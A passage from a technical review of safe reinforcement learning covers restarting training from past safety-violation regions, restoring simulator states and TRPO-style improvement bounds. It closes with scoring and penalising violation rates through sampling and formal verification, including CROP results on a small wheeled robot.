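Weighting regions by volume is the same as drawing uniformly from all of them combined. It works poorly for merged boxes, because a single merge can multiply a region's volume by a thousand or more and give that region almost every restart. Marzari and colleagues describe their restart distribution as uniform over the combined regions, which would mean weighting by volume. But their pseudocode picks a region first and then a state inside it. This weights the regions equally, which suits their aim of sampling evenly across different violations.

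In 2018, Tavakoli and colleagues compared equal and unequal weights for choosing restart states, using single states instead of regions. One version of their program drew uniformly from the agent's 20,000 most recent states, and another favoured those where the critic's prediction had been most wrong. The second version's weights were proportional to the error raised to the power 0.4, so a tenfold larger error made a state 2.5 times as likely to be chosen. The weighted version did slightly better on HalfCheetah and worse on Humanoid, a harder task with a two-legged robot. A further informal comparison was inconclusive.

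#### Weighting by the number of failures

Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, weight restarts toward the points in a card game where the agent loses. A winning run takes several hundred decisions, and most defeats come in late fights that the agent rarely reaches. In one early measurement, the boss fight of the third and last act accounted for 7% of the agent's decisions and 59% of its losses.

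Half of the training episodes are restarts, divided among 12 situations such as the start of an act or a boss fight. Every ten training updates, the program halves the old loss counts and adds the new ones, so old losses soon have little effect. It also gives every situation at least 1.6% of the restarts.

Chen and Xie tested the weighting with two of the game's characters, training three agents per character with each method. With the character Regent, the agents won 10.6% of test games when restarts were weighted by loss counts. They won 7.0% with equal weights and also 7.0% with no restarts, so restarts helped this character only when weighted by loss counts. With Silent, the win rates for all three methods were between 5.2% and 5.6%. Three agents per method are too few to estimate how large the benefit usually is.

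Failure counts can also direct practice to the wrong place, as an example from the same paper shows. Suppose an agent has to pass two stages, and succeeds at the first 60% of the time and at the second 50% of the time. In 100 runs, it loses 40 in the first stage, loses 30 in the second and wins 30. The counts therefore favour practising the first stage, but raising its success rate by 10 percentage points would add five wins, while the same improvement in the second would add six.

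The same bias can arise with a safety constraint if a collision ends the episode. A robot that often crashes at the first corner rarely reaches the second, so the second corner's failure count understates its danger. The failure rate per visit does not have this bias. In the card game example, it is 40% for the first stage and 50% for the second, which ranks them correctly.

#### Weighting by the current failure rate

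Programs that train robots to copy recorded movements often weight their starting points by recent failure rates. Liao and colleagues average the failure rate for each segment of a movement over time, so that a few unlucky episodes don't change the weights abruptly, and mix the result with a uniform distribution to prevent forgetting. *ZEST* (2026) also keeps a uniform share, but it makes each segment's weight proportional to exp(f/τ), where f is the segment's failure level and τ is a temperature. A lower τ concentrates restarts more strongly on hard segments. With failure levels of 0.8 and 0.2, the harder segment gets 20 times the weight of the easier one at τ = 0.2, and 1.8 times at τ = 1.

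*X-WBC* caps each failure rate at 50 times the mean to limit how many restarts go to segments that the agent cannot learn. Suppose one of 500 regions contains only lost states, from which every restart fails, and the agent fails in 0.1% of restarts from each of the others. The lost region would take 67% of the region restarts without the cap and 23% with it. That is still too much, so the earlier checks for lost states remain necessary.

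Chen and Xie use a different rule to choose between the saved states of one situation. They estimate the chance of losing from a state as q = (losses + 1) ÷ (restarts + 2) and give it the weight

0.1 + 4q(1 − q)

An untried state has q = 0.5 and the maximum weight, 1.1. If the agent loses all or none of 20 restarts from a state, the weight falls to 0.27, so the rule gives little weight to both hopeless and solved states. The rule lowers the weight too much for a safety constraint, because a region where the agent fails 5% of the time may still be far too dangerous but would get a weight of only 0.29.

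All these rules need enough restarts to estimate a failure rate. With 500 equally weighted regions, ten results from each would take 250 epochs, by which time the policy would have changed. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (Mehra, Capone and Schneider, 2025) gets more from each episode by sharing its result with similar start states. If an episode could have lasted H steps but ended after L, its start state gets the weight (H − L) ÷ H, with a small minimum, and the program moves the weights of similar states towards the same value. An episode that ends after 20 of 200 possible steps gives a weight of 0.9. The method sped up learning in a maze where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge between pits of lava. In a task where success also ends the episode, the program would have to distinguish early successes from early failures.

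The alternative is to measure the failure rates in separate test runs. *BlinkMimic* does this every 125 training iterations, because failures during training are partly due to added random disturbances that the finished policy will not face. The program multiplies the old failure counts by 0.7 before adding the new ones, and uses the resulting map for only 15% of restarts. Testing 500 violation regions, with 20 runs per region and 20 steps per run, would take 200,000 steps, as many as ten epochs of training in the navigation task. This is practical if done occasionally, or if each epoch tests only a sample of the regions.

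### Which violations to count

Counting the violations that happen after restarts can distort the region weights. Suppose two corners are equally dangerous, but by chance the robot's first three collisions all happen at one of them. If the program weights regions by their collision counts, that corner gets more restarts, which produce more collisions there and keep its count ahead.

Chen and Xie count only the losses from complete runs that began at an ordinary start, and they save restart states only from those runs. *RedirectMimic* also leaves its special starts out of the failure statistics. ε-retrain logs violations from every episode, including restarted ones. This does less harm when regions are weighted equally, but a restarted robot that crashes in slightly different ways can still fill the collection with regions from one corner.

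Tavakoli and colleagues faced a similar problem in a version of their method that restarts from the agent's best episodes. In a task with many goals, episodes with an easy goal score highest, so the program would restart from them and soon store little else. To prevent this, the program records which ordinary episode each restarted episode came from and keeps at most ten per ordinary episode. A collection of violation regions could likewise keep at most ten regions descended from any one ordinary episode.

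Restart outcomes are still useful for estimating the failure rate within a region, since dividing by the number of restarts removes the effect of visiting the region more often. The raw counts, however, need to come from ordinary episodes alone.

### Restoring the state

Marzari and colleagues write that the environment resets to a configuration similar to the one where the violation happened, but they do not explain how to build that configuration from the 22 readings that define a region. The most reliable way is to save the simulator's full state with each log entry. To start from other states in the region, the program can load the saved state, shift the robot's position and heading slightly, and let the simulator compute the new readings. If the readings fall outside the region, or the robot now overlaps an obstacle, the program tries another shift, so every state it accepts is one that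 can occur.

Even a complete set of readings can omit something that affects what happens next. Suppose the robot's brakes take 0.2 s to engage. If they are already engaged when the robot is 1.2 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it stops 0.2 m short. If the program restores the same distance and speed but leaves the brakes released, the robot travels 0.4 m before it starts to slow down, so it can no longer avoid hitting the wall.

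Li and colleagues give a detailed example of what an exact restoration takes. For each failure of their simulated robot arm they store the observations, the past actions, the simulator's state and the layout of the furniture. To return to it, their program

1. rebuilds the layout and loads the simulator's state,
2. works out the internal state of the gripper's controller from the preceding actions,
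3. checks that the restored physical state is exactly equal to the recorded one, and
4. clears any stored observations and planned actions left over from the previous episode.

The policy plans ten actions at a time, or half a second of movement, so without the last step the robot could begin by carrying out a plan made for a different situation. A policy that relies on its memory of earlier observations would need that memory restored to match the restart state.

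If a simulator cannot save its state but behaves identically every time, the program can return to a state by replaying the episode up to that point. Chen and Xie store the game's random seed and the agent's actions, replay them, and compare a fingerprint of the resulting observation with the stored one. In one run, all 3,765 restarts matched. The fingerprint does not cover hidden variables, so an error in those would show up only later. Replaying also increased the number of decisions the simulator had to process by 45% to 50% in their comparison.

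Restoring the seed can also repeat the random events that follow, so an agent in a simulator with random wind might learn to handle one particular gust. When the aim is training rather than reproducing a failure exactly, choosing a new seed after the restart gives the agent more varied practice.

### Starting the critic again

PPO evaluates an action by comparing the rewards that followed with the critic's prediction. A critic trained from ordinary starts has had little data from states close to failure, so its predictions can be badly wrong inside a violation region.

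CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic trained almost entirely on successful episodes will predict a return of about 100 from nearly any state. VESPA also subtracts 100 when the agent reaches an unsafe state, a penalty that the original training did not include. If the pole falls after 10 steps, the discounted return is about −82, and if the agent keeps it up for 30 steps, the return is about −49. The simplest advantage calculation subtracts the critic's prediction from the return, which gives these attempts advantages of −182 and −149. Both are strongly negative, although the second attempt was much better.

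König and colleagues therefore replace the critic with an untrained one before each round of fine-tuning but keep the trained policy. The new critic's first predictions are useless, and it has only 100,000 steps per round to improve. On CartPole its learning rate is more than four times that of the policy, which should help it catch up. No one has published a comparison with keeping the old critic, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The case for a new critic is weaker in ε-retrain, which starts mixing in restarts early in training and changes ε slowly, so the critic can adapt.

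Off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored experience, also depend on a critic. *Adaptive Restart Distributions for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (Saia, 2025) explains that such a critic interpolates between the states it was trained on. Restarts in distant or disconnected parts of the state space leave large gaps between those states, which can make the critic's estimates unstable. This risk is lower for regions from the training log, since they surround states that the agent has reached. Regions that a search program finds may be much further from the agent's usual paths.

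### Training without a resettable simulator

Without such a simulator, a physical robot can still learn to return to its starting position. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) tests this idea in simulation by training two policies together, one that attempts the task and one that returns the robot to a normal start. The reset policy's critic estimates how likely a reset is to succeed after each action the task policy proposes. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over before the robot carries out the action. A person has to step in only when several reset attempts have failed.

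In a task where a robot pushes a puck, this method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training and eventually earned the same reward. In another, where a running robot could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets and earned more reward.

Learned resets of this kind supply only ordinary starts. They cannot put the robot back 1.2 m from a wall, moving at 2 m/s, and the early takeovers keep it away from the states in the violation regions, where it is meant to practice. A team that wants region restarts for a physical robot therefore has to train it in simulation first, as Marzari and colleagues did before transferring their navigation policies to a real robot.

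## What the theoretical guarantees cover

Marzari and colleagues proved a guarantee of monotonic improvement for ε-retrain, meaning that the expected return never falls if each update changes the policy little enough. They extended the proof behind TRPO to a mixture of ordinary starts and region starts. The result is correct apart from some minor errors in the printed formulas, but it applies only to the return averaged over the mixed starts. The return from ordinary starts can still fall, and violations can still increase.

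### Advantage and the surrogate objective

The value V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy π. Q(s, a) is the expected return when it takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the braking robot is in a state where braking leads to a return of 10 and coasting to a return of −90, and its policy brakes with probability 0.90. Then V = 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 90 = 0, so braking has an advantage of 10 and coasting an advantage of −90. In this state, a new policy π′ that brakes with probability 0.95 has an expected advantage of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5 over the old one. Ā(s) denotes this expected advantage in the formulas below.

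The return of the new policy is exactly

J(π′) = J(π) + the expected sum of γᵗĀ(sₜ) over the states that π′ visits

Each advantage equals the reward plus the discounted value of the next state minus the value of the current state. Adding the advantages therefore cancels every value except the first, which leaves the difference between the two returns.

Using this identity directly would mean running every candidate policy to find out which states it visits. TRPO instead maximises a surrogate objective:

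L(π′) = J(π) + the expected sum of γᵗĀ(sₜ) over the states that π visits

The program already has data on those states. At π′ = π, the surrogate L has the same value and gradient as the true return J, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. Schulman and colleagues worked out how small the step has to be.

### TRPO's lower bound

Let α be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Raising the probability of braking from 0.90 to 0.95 gives α = 0.05. Let k be the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions. Then

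J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4kγα² ÷ (1 − γ)²

In the proof, both policies run with the same random numbers, so that in any state they choose different actions with probability at most α.

1. When the two actions agree, their advantages are equal. When they differ, their advantages differ by at most 2k. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so Ā(s) can be no larger than 2αk in either direction.
2. Until the first disagreement, both runs pass through the same states and the surrogate makes no error. The chance of a disagreement before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ.
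3. After a disagreement the runs may be in different states, where their values of Ā differ by at most 4αk.
4. The error at step t is therefore at most 4αk × [1 − (1 − α)ᵗ]. Adding up these errors, with the discount, gives no more than the error term in the bound.

The surrogate's error grows with the square of α because an error requires two disagreements. The first sends the runs into different states, and the surrogate is wrong there only if a second disagreement occurs.

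Kakade and Langford had proved a similar bound in 2002 for a narrower type of update, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and a different one with probability α. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any pair of stochastic policies. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from their result to unify reinforcement learning algorithms for language models.

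The bound is very cautious. Suppose every state is like the robot's, so that k = 90 and the new policy gains 5 at each step. With γ = 0.99, the gains total 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500. The error term is 4 × 90 × 0.99 × 0.05² ÷ 0.01² = 8,910, so the bound guarantees only that the return will not fall by more than 8,410. It would guarantee an improvement only if the update raised the probability of braking by less than 0.003.

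### Extending the bound to mixed starts

When some episodes start in violation regions, training maximises

J_mix(π) = (1 − ε) J_ord(π) + ε J_reg(π)

where J_ord is the expected return from ordinary starts and J_reg is the expected return from region starts. The surrogate divides in the same way. Its error is therefore at most 1 − ε times the error for ordinary starts plus ε times the error for region starts.

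TRPO's proof works for any restart distribution, because α limits how far the policies differ in every state, wherever the episode began. Applying the proof to each part separately gives Lemma 2 of the ε-retrain paper:

|J_mix(π′) − L_mix(π′)| ≤ [(1 − ε)k + εk′] × 4γα² ÷ (1 − γ)²

k′ is the largest absolute advantage in the states the agent can reach from region starts. If k = 90, k′ = 60 and ε = 0.5, the weighted average of k and k′ is 75, and the error term is a sixth smaller than with k alone.

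Marzari and colleagues conclude that the mixture never makes the bound worse than TRPO's, because k′ ≤ k. As their appendix explains, k′ ≤ k holds because k is a maximum over all states and actions, while k′ is a maximum over only some of them. The appendix's algebra does not prove the conclusion, because it starts from the inequality they need, (1 − ε)k + εk′ ≤ k, and rearranges it into k′ ≤ k.

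This argument requires k to cover the whole state space. The lemma defines k from episodes that begin at ordinary starts, which is equivalent only because Marzari and colleagues assume that ordinary starts are uniform over all states. Many environments start episodes in a much narrower range of states. If k covered only the states that ordinary episodes reach, other states could have larger advantages, and k′ could exceed k.

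They also suggest that the tighter bound helps explain why ε-retrain performs well. This is doubtful because k′ may often equal k. Advantages tend to be largest where one action avoids a collision and another causes it, and violation regions are meant to contain those states. Even when k′ is smaller, the tighter bound only permits slightly larger updates.

### Errors in the printed formulas

TRPO limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between policies, so Schulman and colleagues also state their bound in those terms. The squared total variation distance is never larger than the KL divergence, which allows them to replace α² with the largest KL divergence in any state. The penalty is then that divergence multiplied by

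4kγ ÷ (1 − γ)²

The final result of the ε-retrain paper has 1 − γ² in the denominator where it should have (1 − γ)². The version that Marzari and colleagues published in 2025 has the same error, although they quote the TRPO formula correctly in Lemma 1. At γ = 0.99, the value they use in training, 1 − γ² is 0.0199 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the printed constant is 199 times too small.

The difference can reverse the conclusion. When the robot's probability of braking rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the KL divergence is about 0.0207 and the surrogate predicts a gain of 500.

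| Denominator | Penalty | Guaranteed change in return |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − γ)², correct | 73,600 | No worse than −73,100 |
| 1 − γ², as printed | 370 | At least +130 |

The proof does not support the improvement that the printed formula implies. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* uses a tighter version of the inequality, which halves the correct penalty but still leaves it far above 500.

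Marzari and colleagues also define α as the largest KL divergence, but the proof needs the total variation distance. In this example, their definition would make α² about 0.0004 instead of 0.0025, and the error term nearly six times too small. These slips do not affect their experiments, because the training program never calculates the bound, but they would mislead someone who used the formula to decide how far a policy can safely change.

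### Better under the mixture, worse from ordinary starts

Suppose policy A has an average return of 10 from ordinary starts and 2 from starts in the region, while policy B has 9 and 6. If a fraction ε of episodes start in the region, A averages 10 − 8ε and B averages 9 − 3ε, so B is better whenever ε exceeds 0.2.

| ε | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
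| 1 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

At ε = 0.5, an update from A to B counts as an improvement even though the return from ordinary starts falls from 10 to 9. The same is true of any update that raises the return from the regions by more than it lowers the return from ordinary starts. ε-retrain's best schedule keeps ε at 0.5 or above, so this applies throughout its training.

B may well be the policy the designer wants if the low return from the regions reflects collisions. But the guarantee doesn't show whether it is, and a designer who cares about ordinary performance has to measure that separately.

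The guarantee also applies to one update at a time, with ε and the regions fixed. If ε later fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the agent could switch from A to B and then back to A, and both changes would count as improvements. Adding a region changes the objective, just as changing ε does. Successive improvements build on one another only once ε and the regions stop changing.

### Reward and violations

Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns the main reward. In their experiments without a Lagrangian multiplier, the agent loses 0.1 of reward for each violation, so an update that earns 1 more from the task but causes five more violations would raise the return by 0.5. The running tasks create this kind of conflict because the reward grows with speed and the constraint is a speed limit. For the navigation tasks, Marzari and colleagues used formal verification to check how often the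 trained policies would collide.

A multiplier can increase the penalty for violations, but it also changes during training. As with ε, this means each update has a different objective, so improving at every update does not guarantee an overall improvement.

The same proof would work with costs in place of rewards, since it does not depend on what the numbers represent. It would then limit how much the expected total cost can rise under the mixed starts. That bound would be relevant to a limit on cumulative cost, but it could not guarantee that a constraint holds in every state.

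### Why region practice can help from ordinary starts

Kakade and Langford's theoretical argument for changing the restart distribution does concern performance from the original starts. It follows from the identity for the difference between two returns. If π* is the best policy, then the current policy's shortfall from ordinary starts depends on the advantages still available in the states that π* visits. Training can measure and reduce those advantages only in the states that it visits itself. This gives

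shortfall ≤ largest visit ratio × advantage still available in training

The visit ratio compares how often π* visits a state with how often the agent visits it during training. The second factor adds up how much the agent could gain by switching to the best action in each state it visits during training.

Suppose the best policy, π*, spends 1% of its time in a state and training spends 0.001% there. The ratio is 1,000, so the agent may seem to have almost nothing left to learn in training and still perform much worse than π*. Starting more episodes near that state reduces the ratio. According to Tavakoli and colleagues, Kakade and Langford showed that, under certain conditions, starting episodes more uniformly across states improves performance on the original task.

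Restarting from violation regions spreads practice less evenly than uniform starts do, because it adds practice only in those regions and in the states that follow. States that the agent reaches only from ordinary starts get less practice than before, but with ε = 0.5 they keep at least half of their visits, so their ratios can at most double. There is no such limit at ε = 1, the value at which ε-retrain begins.

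This supports keeping a substantial share of ordinary starts. It also assumes that training can find one policy that does well in all of these states.

### When new starts change the best policy

Whether such a policy is available depends on how the agent represents its behaviour. Tavakoli and colleagues first consider a table with a separate entry for every state, so that updating one state does not affect any other. A policy is optimal from a state only if it is also optimal from every state it can reach, so extra starting states do not create a conflict. If A and B in the earlier example were stored as tables, the same policy would be best at every value of ε, earning at least 10 from ordinary starts and at least 6 from the regions.

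A neural network or a small decision tree has far fewer parameters than there are states, so such conflicts can arise. Training then gives the most weight to the states the agent visits most, so new starting states can change which of the available policies is best.

For example, suppose the braking robot can learn only one braking distance for all speeds. Braking 1.2 m from the wall suits a speed of 2 m/s, but at 1 m/s the robot needs only 0.25 m and would stop 0.95 m short of the wall. If its deliveries require it to stop close to the wall, restarting training from high-speed states will reduce collisions but make the slow deliveries worse. A policy that also takes speed into account can avoid collisions at high speed and still stop close to the wall at low speed.

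Tavakoli and colleagues recommend two ways to reduce this problem. One is to keep all the original starts in the mixture, as ε-retrain and VESPA do whenever ε is below 1. The other is to use a policy with enough capacity for the task. They expect large neural networks to have enough capacity for many problems, although nobody can guarantee it. VESPA's trees are less likely to have enough, since they have at most 128 leaves. Tavakoli and colleagues also argue that some bias may be worth accepting on very hard tasks if the agent would not learn a reasonable policy without the restarts.

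### Why practical algorithms fall outside the theory

Marzari and colleagues note that most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms do not meet the conditions of the improvement bound. TRPO, for example, estimates advantages from a limited number of episodes, while the proof assumes exact values. TRPO also caps the average KL divergence across states instead of using the penalty in the bound, because Schulman and colleagues found that the penalty would make the updates very small and that enforcing a cap in every state would be impractical.

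Because TRPO limits the average divergence across visited states, one update can still change the policy a lot in a rarely visited state. The ε-retrain experiments use a limit of 0.01. If 1% of the visited states lie near a failure and the policy stays the same everywhere else, the divergence near the failure can be as high as 1, which is enough to raise the probability of braking there from 50% to 96%. If restarts raise the share of such states to half, the permitted divergence there falls to 0.02, and the probability can rise only to about 60%. Region restarts therefore limit policy changes in the regions more tightly, while also giving the agent more data there.

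*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a weaker guarantee for updates that satisfy an average limit. The return may fall, but by no more than an amount that depends on the limit.

PPO is further from the original theory because it places no limit on the divergence. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), PPO's objective does not define a formal trust region, which is a set of policies close to the old one that the update must stay within. It does fit mirror learning, a different framework with its own guarantees of improvement and convergence. Lemma 2 does not use that framework, so the lemma does not explain the results of ε-retrain with PPO.

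### Value-based methods

Value-based methods learn how good each action is and then choose the best one. A 2026 extension of ε-retrain's theory covers them too, showing that region restarts preserve the underlying algorithm's convergence without additional assumptions.

Q-learning, the standard example, shows why this is plausible. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the program moves its estimate Q(s, a) a small distance towards

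r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

The size of the move is the learning rate. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) gives the standard conditions under which the estimates converge to the best possible values with probability 1:

- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meets this condition.
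- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, in any order.

Region restarts change the order and frequency of the visits, which the second condition allows. If ordinary starts and random exploration were enough to reach every state and action, they remain enough when the program keeps a fixed share of ordinary starts. Restarts also do not distort what the agent learns from each visit. Tavakoli and colleagues point out that every transition after a restart still comes from the environment, so restarts do not need the statistical correction that replaying selected past experiences requires.

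This guarantee is stronger than Lemma 2. Q-learning converges to the best value in every state, so in the limit there is no trade-off between ordinary and region starts. But the standard result applies to a table of values. With a neural network instead, the estimates may not converge, and new starts can again change which solution the network learns.

Convergence guarantees also don't cover how fast the agent learns. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that an agent's estimate of an action's value in a state tends to be more accurate the more often it has tried that action there, and that the choice of starting states affects how often it does so. Region restarts can therefore speed up learning near violations and slow it down elsewhere.

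The result does not extend to every method that learns values. One exception is Monte Carlo Exploring Starts, which uses the actual return from each episode instead of the estimated value of the next state. Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026), in *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, tested it in a three-state environment where the agent earns 1 for moving and nothing for staying. They drew 10% of the starts uniformly from all states and actions, and chose the rest with a rule that depended on the current policy. In 99.6% of runs, the estimates settled at about 1.6 for both actions in every state, although always moving is worth about 5.3.

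The learning rates caused the problem. Each one was 1 divided by the number of times that estimate had been updated, so the estimate for the better action, which had been updated more often, changed in smaller steps. Whenever the agent found the best policy, the estimates for staying rose faster than those for moving and eventually reached them. Q-learning avoids this because it always updates toward the value of the best next action, whatever policy the agent is following.

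Oliviers and Vinnicombe corrected the version that updates only the first state and action of each episode. They divide the learning rate by the probability of choosing that action in that starting state. This does not require knowing the probability of each starting state, so it would also work when the collection of violation regions changes, as long as every state and action keeps at least a small, fixed chance of starting an episode.

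## Scoring the policy inside the regions

An improvement guarantee does not show how often a finished policy still fails, so the designer has to measure it. The violation rate measures it one region at a time. It is the share of the region's volume in which the policy chooses an unsafe action:

violation rate = volume where the policy's action is unsafe ÷ volume of the region

*Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2021) introduced ProVe, a program that calculates this rate for a neural network. The paper applied ProVe to mobile robots, robot arms and an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark.

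Suppose the braking robot's region covers distances from 1.2 to 1.3 m and speeds from 1.9 to 2.0 m/s, and the designer counts coasting as unsafe everywhere in it. A policy that brakes within 1.25 m of the wall and coasts when further away has a violation rate of 50%.

The result depends on which actions count as unsafe. CROP forbids only the action that caused the recorded accident. If the robot learns not to drive forward into an obstacle but turns into it instead, the rate will be zero in the box that forbids driving forward. CROP adds a box for the turn only after the turn has caused a collision. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this limitation in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, which introduced the rate as a training penalty.

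### Estimating the rate by sampling

The quick method is to draw m states at random from the region, pass them through the policy's network and count the unsafe choices. Marchesini and colleagues identify an unsafe choice by subtracting the forbidden action's score from every action's score. If driving forward is forbidden and scores 3, and the two alternatives score 1 and 2, the differences are 0, −2 and −1. None is positive, so the policy would drive forward, and the state counts as a violation.

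The 95% upper limit of about 3 ÷ m, used earlier for test episodes without a failure, also applies here. If a sample of 10,000 states contains no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%.

| States sampled | Upper limit if none is unsafe | Margin of error if 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±1.9 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | ±0.6 points |
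| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | ±0.06 points |

These limits apply to one region at a time. If 500 regions all had a true rate of 0.03%, about 25 of them would show no violation in 10,000 samples. To be 95% confident about all 500 limits together, the designer would have to raise each one to about 0.09%.

Marchesini and colleagues compared sampling with ProVe on ten policies saved at random points during training. The policies drove a robot with 13 inputs, and the test used three handwritten rules against moving towards a nearby obstacle. ProVe found an average rate of 76.5%. Sampling gave 76.0% with 100 states per region and 76.2% with 10,000.

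The match with only 100 states is close largely because the results are averaged over ten policies and three rules. A single estimate from 100 states would typically be off by about four percentage points. With 10,000 states, the remaining gap of 0.36 points is larger than chance would explain. One possible cause is that the verifier stops splitting very small boxes and counts the undecided ones as unsafe.

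### Counting the violating volume

Formal counting replaces sampled states with whole boxes:

1. Pass the box through the network one layer at a time, using interval arithmetic, to get a range of possible scores for each action.
2. If the ranges show that the policy never chooses an unsafe action in the box, count the box as safe. If they show that it always does, add the box's volume to the violating total.
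3. Otherwise, split the box and repeat.

In the braking robot's region, let x run from 0 at a distance of 1.2 m to 1 at 1.3 m. Suppose the network gives coasting a score of 2x and braking a score of x + 0.5. Over the whole region, coasting scores between 0 and 2 and braking between 0.5 and 1.5. These ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot determine which action scores higher. The ranges still overlap in both halves when the region is split in two. Splitting each half again gives the following results.

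| Distance from the wall | Coasting score | Braking score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.200 to 1.225 m | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Safe |
| 1.225 to 1.250 m | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.75 to 1.0 | Undecided |
| 1.250 to 1.275 m | 1.0 to 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.25 | Undecided |
| 1.275 to 1.300 m | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.25 to 1.5 | Unsafe |

The true rate is therefore between 25% and 75%. One more split narrows this to between 37.5% and 62.5%, and each further split halves the width of the range around the correct answer, 50%. The policy brakes everywhere between 1.225 and 1.250 m, but the verifier cannot confirm this because it calculates the two ranges separately and loses the connection between the scores, much as VESPA's boxes lose the connection between distance and speed.

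Only one feature matters in this example, but the navigation robot has 22. Cutting each of them in half once would produce 2²², or about 4.2 million, boxes. Verifiers avoid many of these by splitting only undecided boxes, but no known method avoids the exponential growth in every case. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, describe the task of listing all the safe parts of a region as #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem, and finding even one of those solutions may take too long.

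In Marchesini and colleagues' comparison, formal counting with ProVe took an average of 157 seconds, while sampling 10,000 states took 0.06 seconds. CROP needs a new rate after every collision. Even with a single stored box, the 800 collision steps per epoch in the earlier example would add 35 hours to each epoch with formal counting, or 48 seconds with sampling. Formal counting is therefore practical only occasionally, usually after training.

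It also helps with restarts by showing where in the region the policy fails. Marzari's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, treats measuring the unsafe volume and locating it as separate problems. Given the locations, a program can replace a large merged region with the small boxes where the policy still chooses an unsafe action, so that fewer restarts go to states the agent already handles.

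### CROP's penalty

After each collision, CROP draws 10,000 states from each stored box, calculates the share of all sampled states in which the current policy would repeat the action recorded with the box, and subtracts that share from the reward.

An ordinary cost penalty is the same for every collision, but CROP's penalty is largest where the policy is consistently wrong. With a single stored box, the penalty is 0.02 if the policy would choose the action that caused the collision in only 2% of the box, as with an unlucky exploratory action, and 0.95 if it would choose that action in 95% of the box.

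The sampled states affect only the size of the penalty. PPO still learns from the action the agent took before the collision and does not train on the sampled states. The agent must therefore still collide to learn, and CROP does not make rare collisions more frequent.

The penalty also shrinks as the policy improves. Once the policy fails in only 1% of a box, the penalty for a collision there is 0.01, although the designer may still consider the collision unacceptable. Adding a fixed amount for every collision would keep the penalty from shrinking toward zero.

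CROP's main practical advantage over restarts is that it does not need a simulator that can return to chosen states. It only runs the sampled states through the policy's network, which takes no simulation steps.

Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, present the penalty and ε-retrain's restarts as two uses of the same regions. A program can use both, just as it can combine restarts with a Lagrangian multiplier. ε-retrain's improvement guarantee covers only the return under the mixed starts. It therefore does not establish that revisiting unsafe regions consistently makes the policy safer, although the paper interprets it as evidence of this.

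### How well the penalty worked

Marzari and colleagues tested CROP on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that had to reach random targets using 21 laser readings and the target's distance and direction. One training environment had fixed obstacles, and the other had obstacles that moved to random positions. They trained PPO in four ways, with ten runs each:

- with CROP's penalty;
- with the same kind of penalty based on five handwritten safety properties;
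- with a plain cost penalty for each collision;
- with a Lagrangian multiplier and a cost limit of 5 for fixed obstacles or 12 for moving ones.

After training, the researchers used formal verification to measure how often each policy broke five handwritten properties. They also tested the policies in an environment not used to train any of them. Each verified figure below is the sum of a policy's five violation rates, in percentage points.

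| Method | Verified sum, fixed obstacles | Verified sum, moving obstacles | Targets reached, new environment | Collision cost, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROP | 1.74 | 1.66 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Handwritten properties | 1.89 | 1.83 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Plain cost penalty | 2.58 | 2.17 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.22 | 2.03 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

CROP had the lowest verified sum in both training environments. Its lead over the plain cost penalty is about five standard errors in each, if the five rates vary independently between runs. Its lead over handwritten properties is only about one standard error with fixed obstacles and 1.4 with moving ones, so it could be due to chance. In both environments, handwritten properties did slightly better on the rules against turning left and right on the spot, and CROP did better on the other three. Matching handwritten properties is a good result,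 because the verification also used handwritten properties, while CROP discovers its own.

The Lagrangian policies kept within their cost limits but reached the fewest targets, in training as well as in the new environment.

The handwritten version had a surprisingly high collision cost of 84.9 in the new environment, although its policies had the second-lowest verified sums. A low rate in a few chosen regions therefore did not predict safe behaviour elsewhere. Some of the cost may come from robots that stayed pressed against an obstacle, since every step in contact added to the total.

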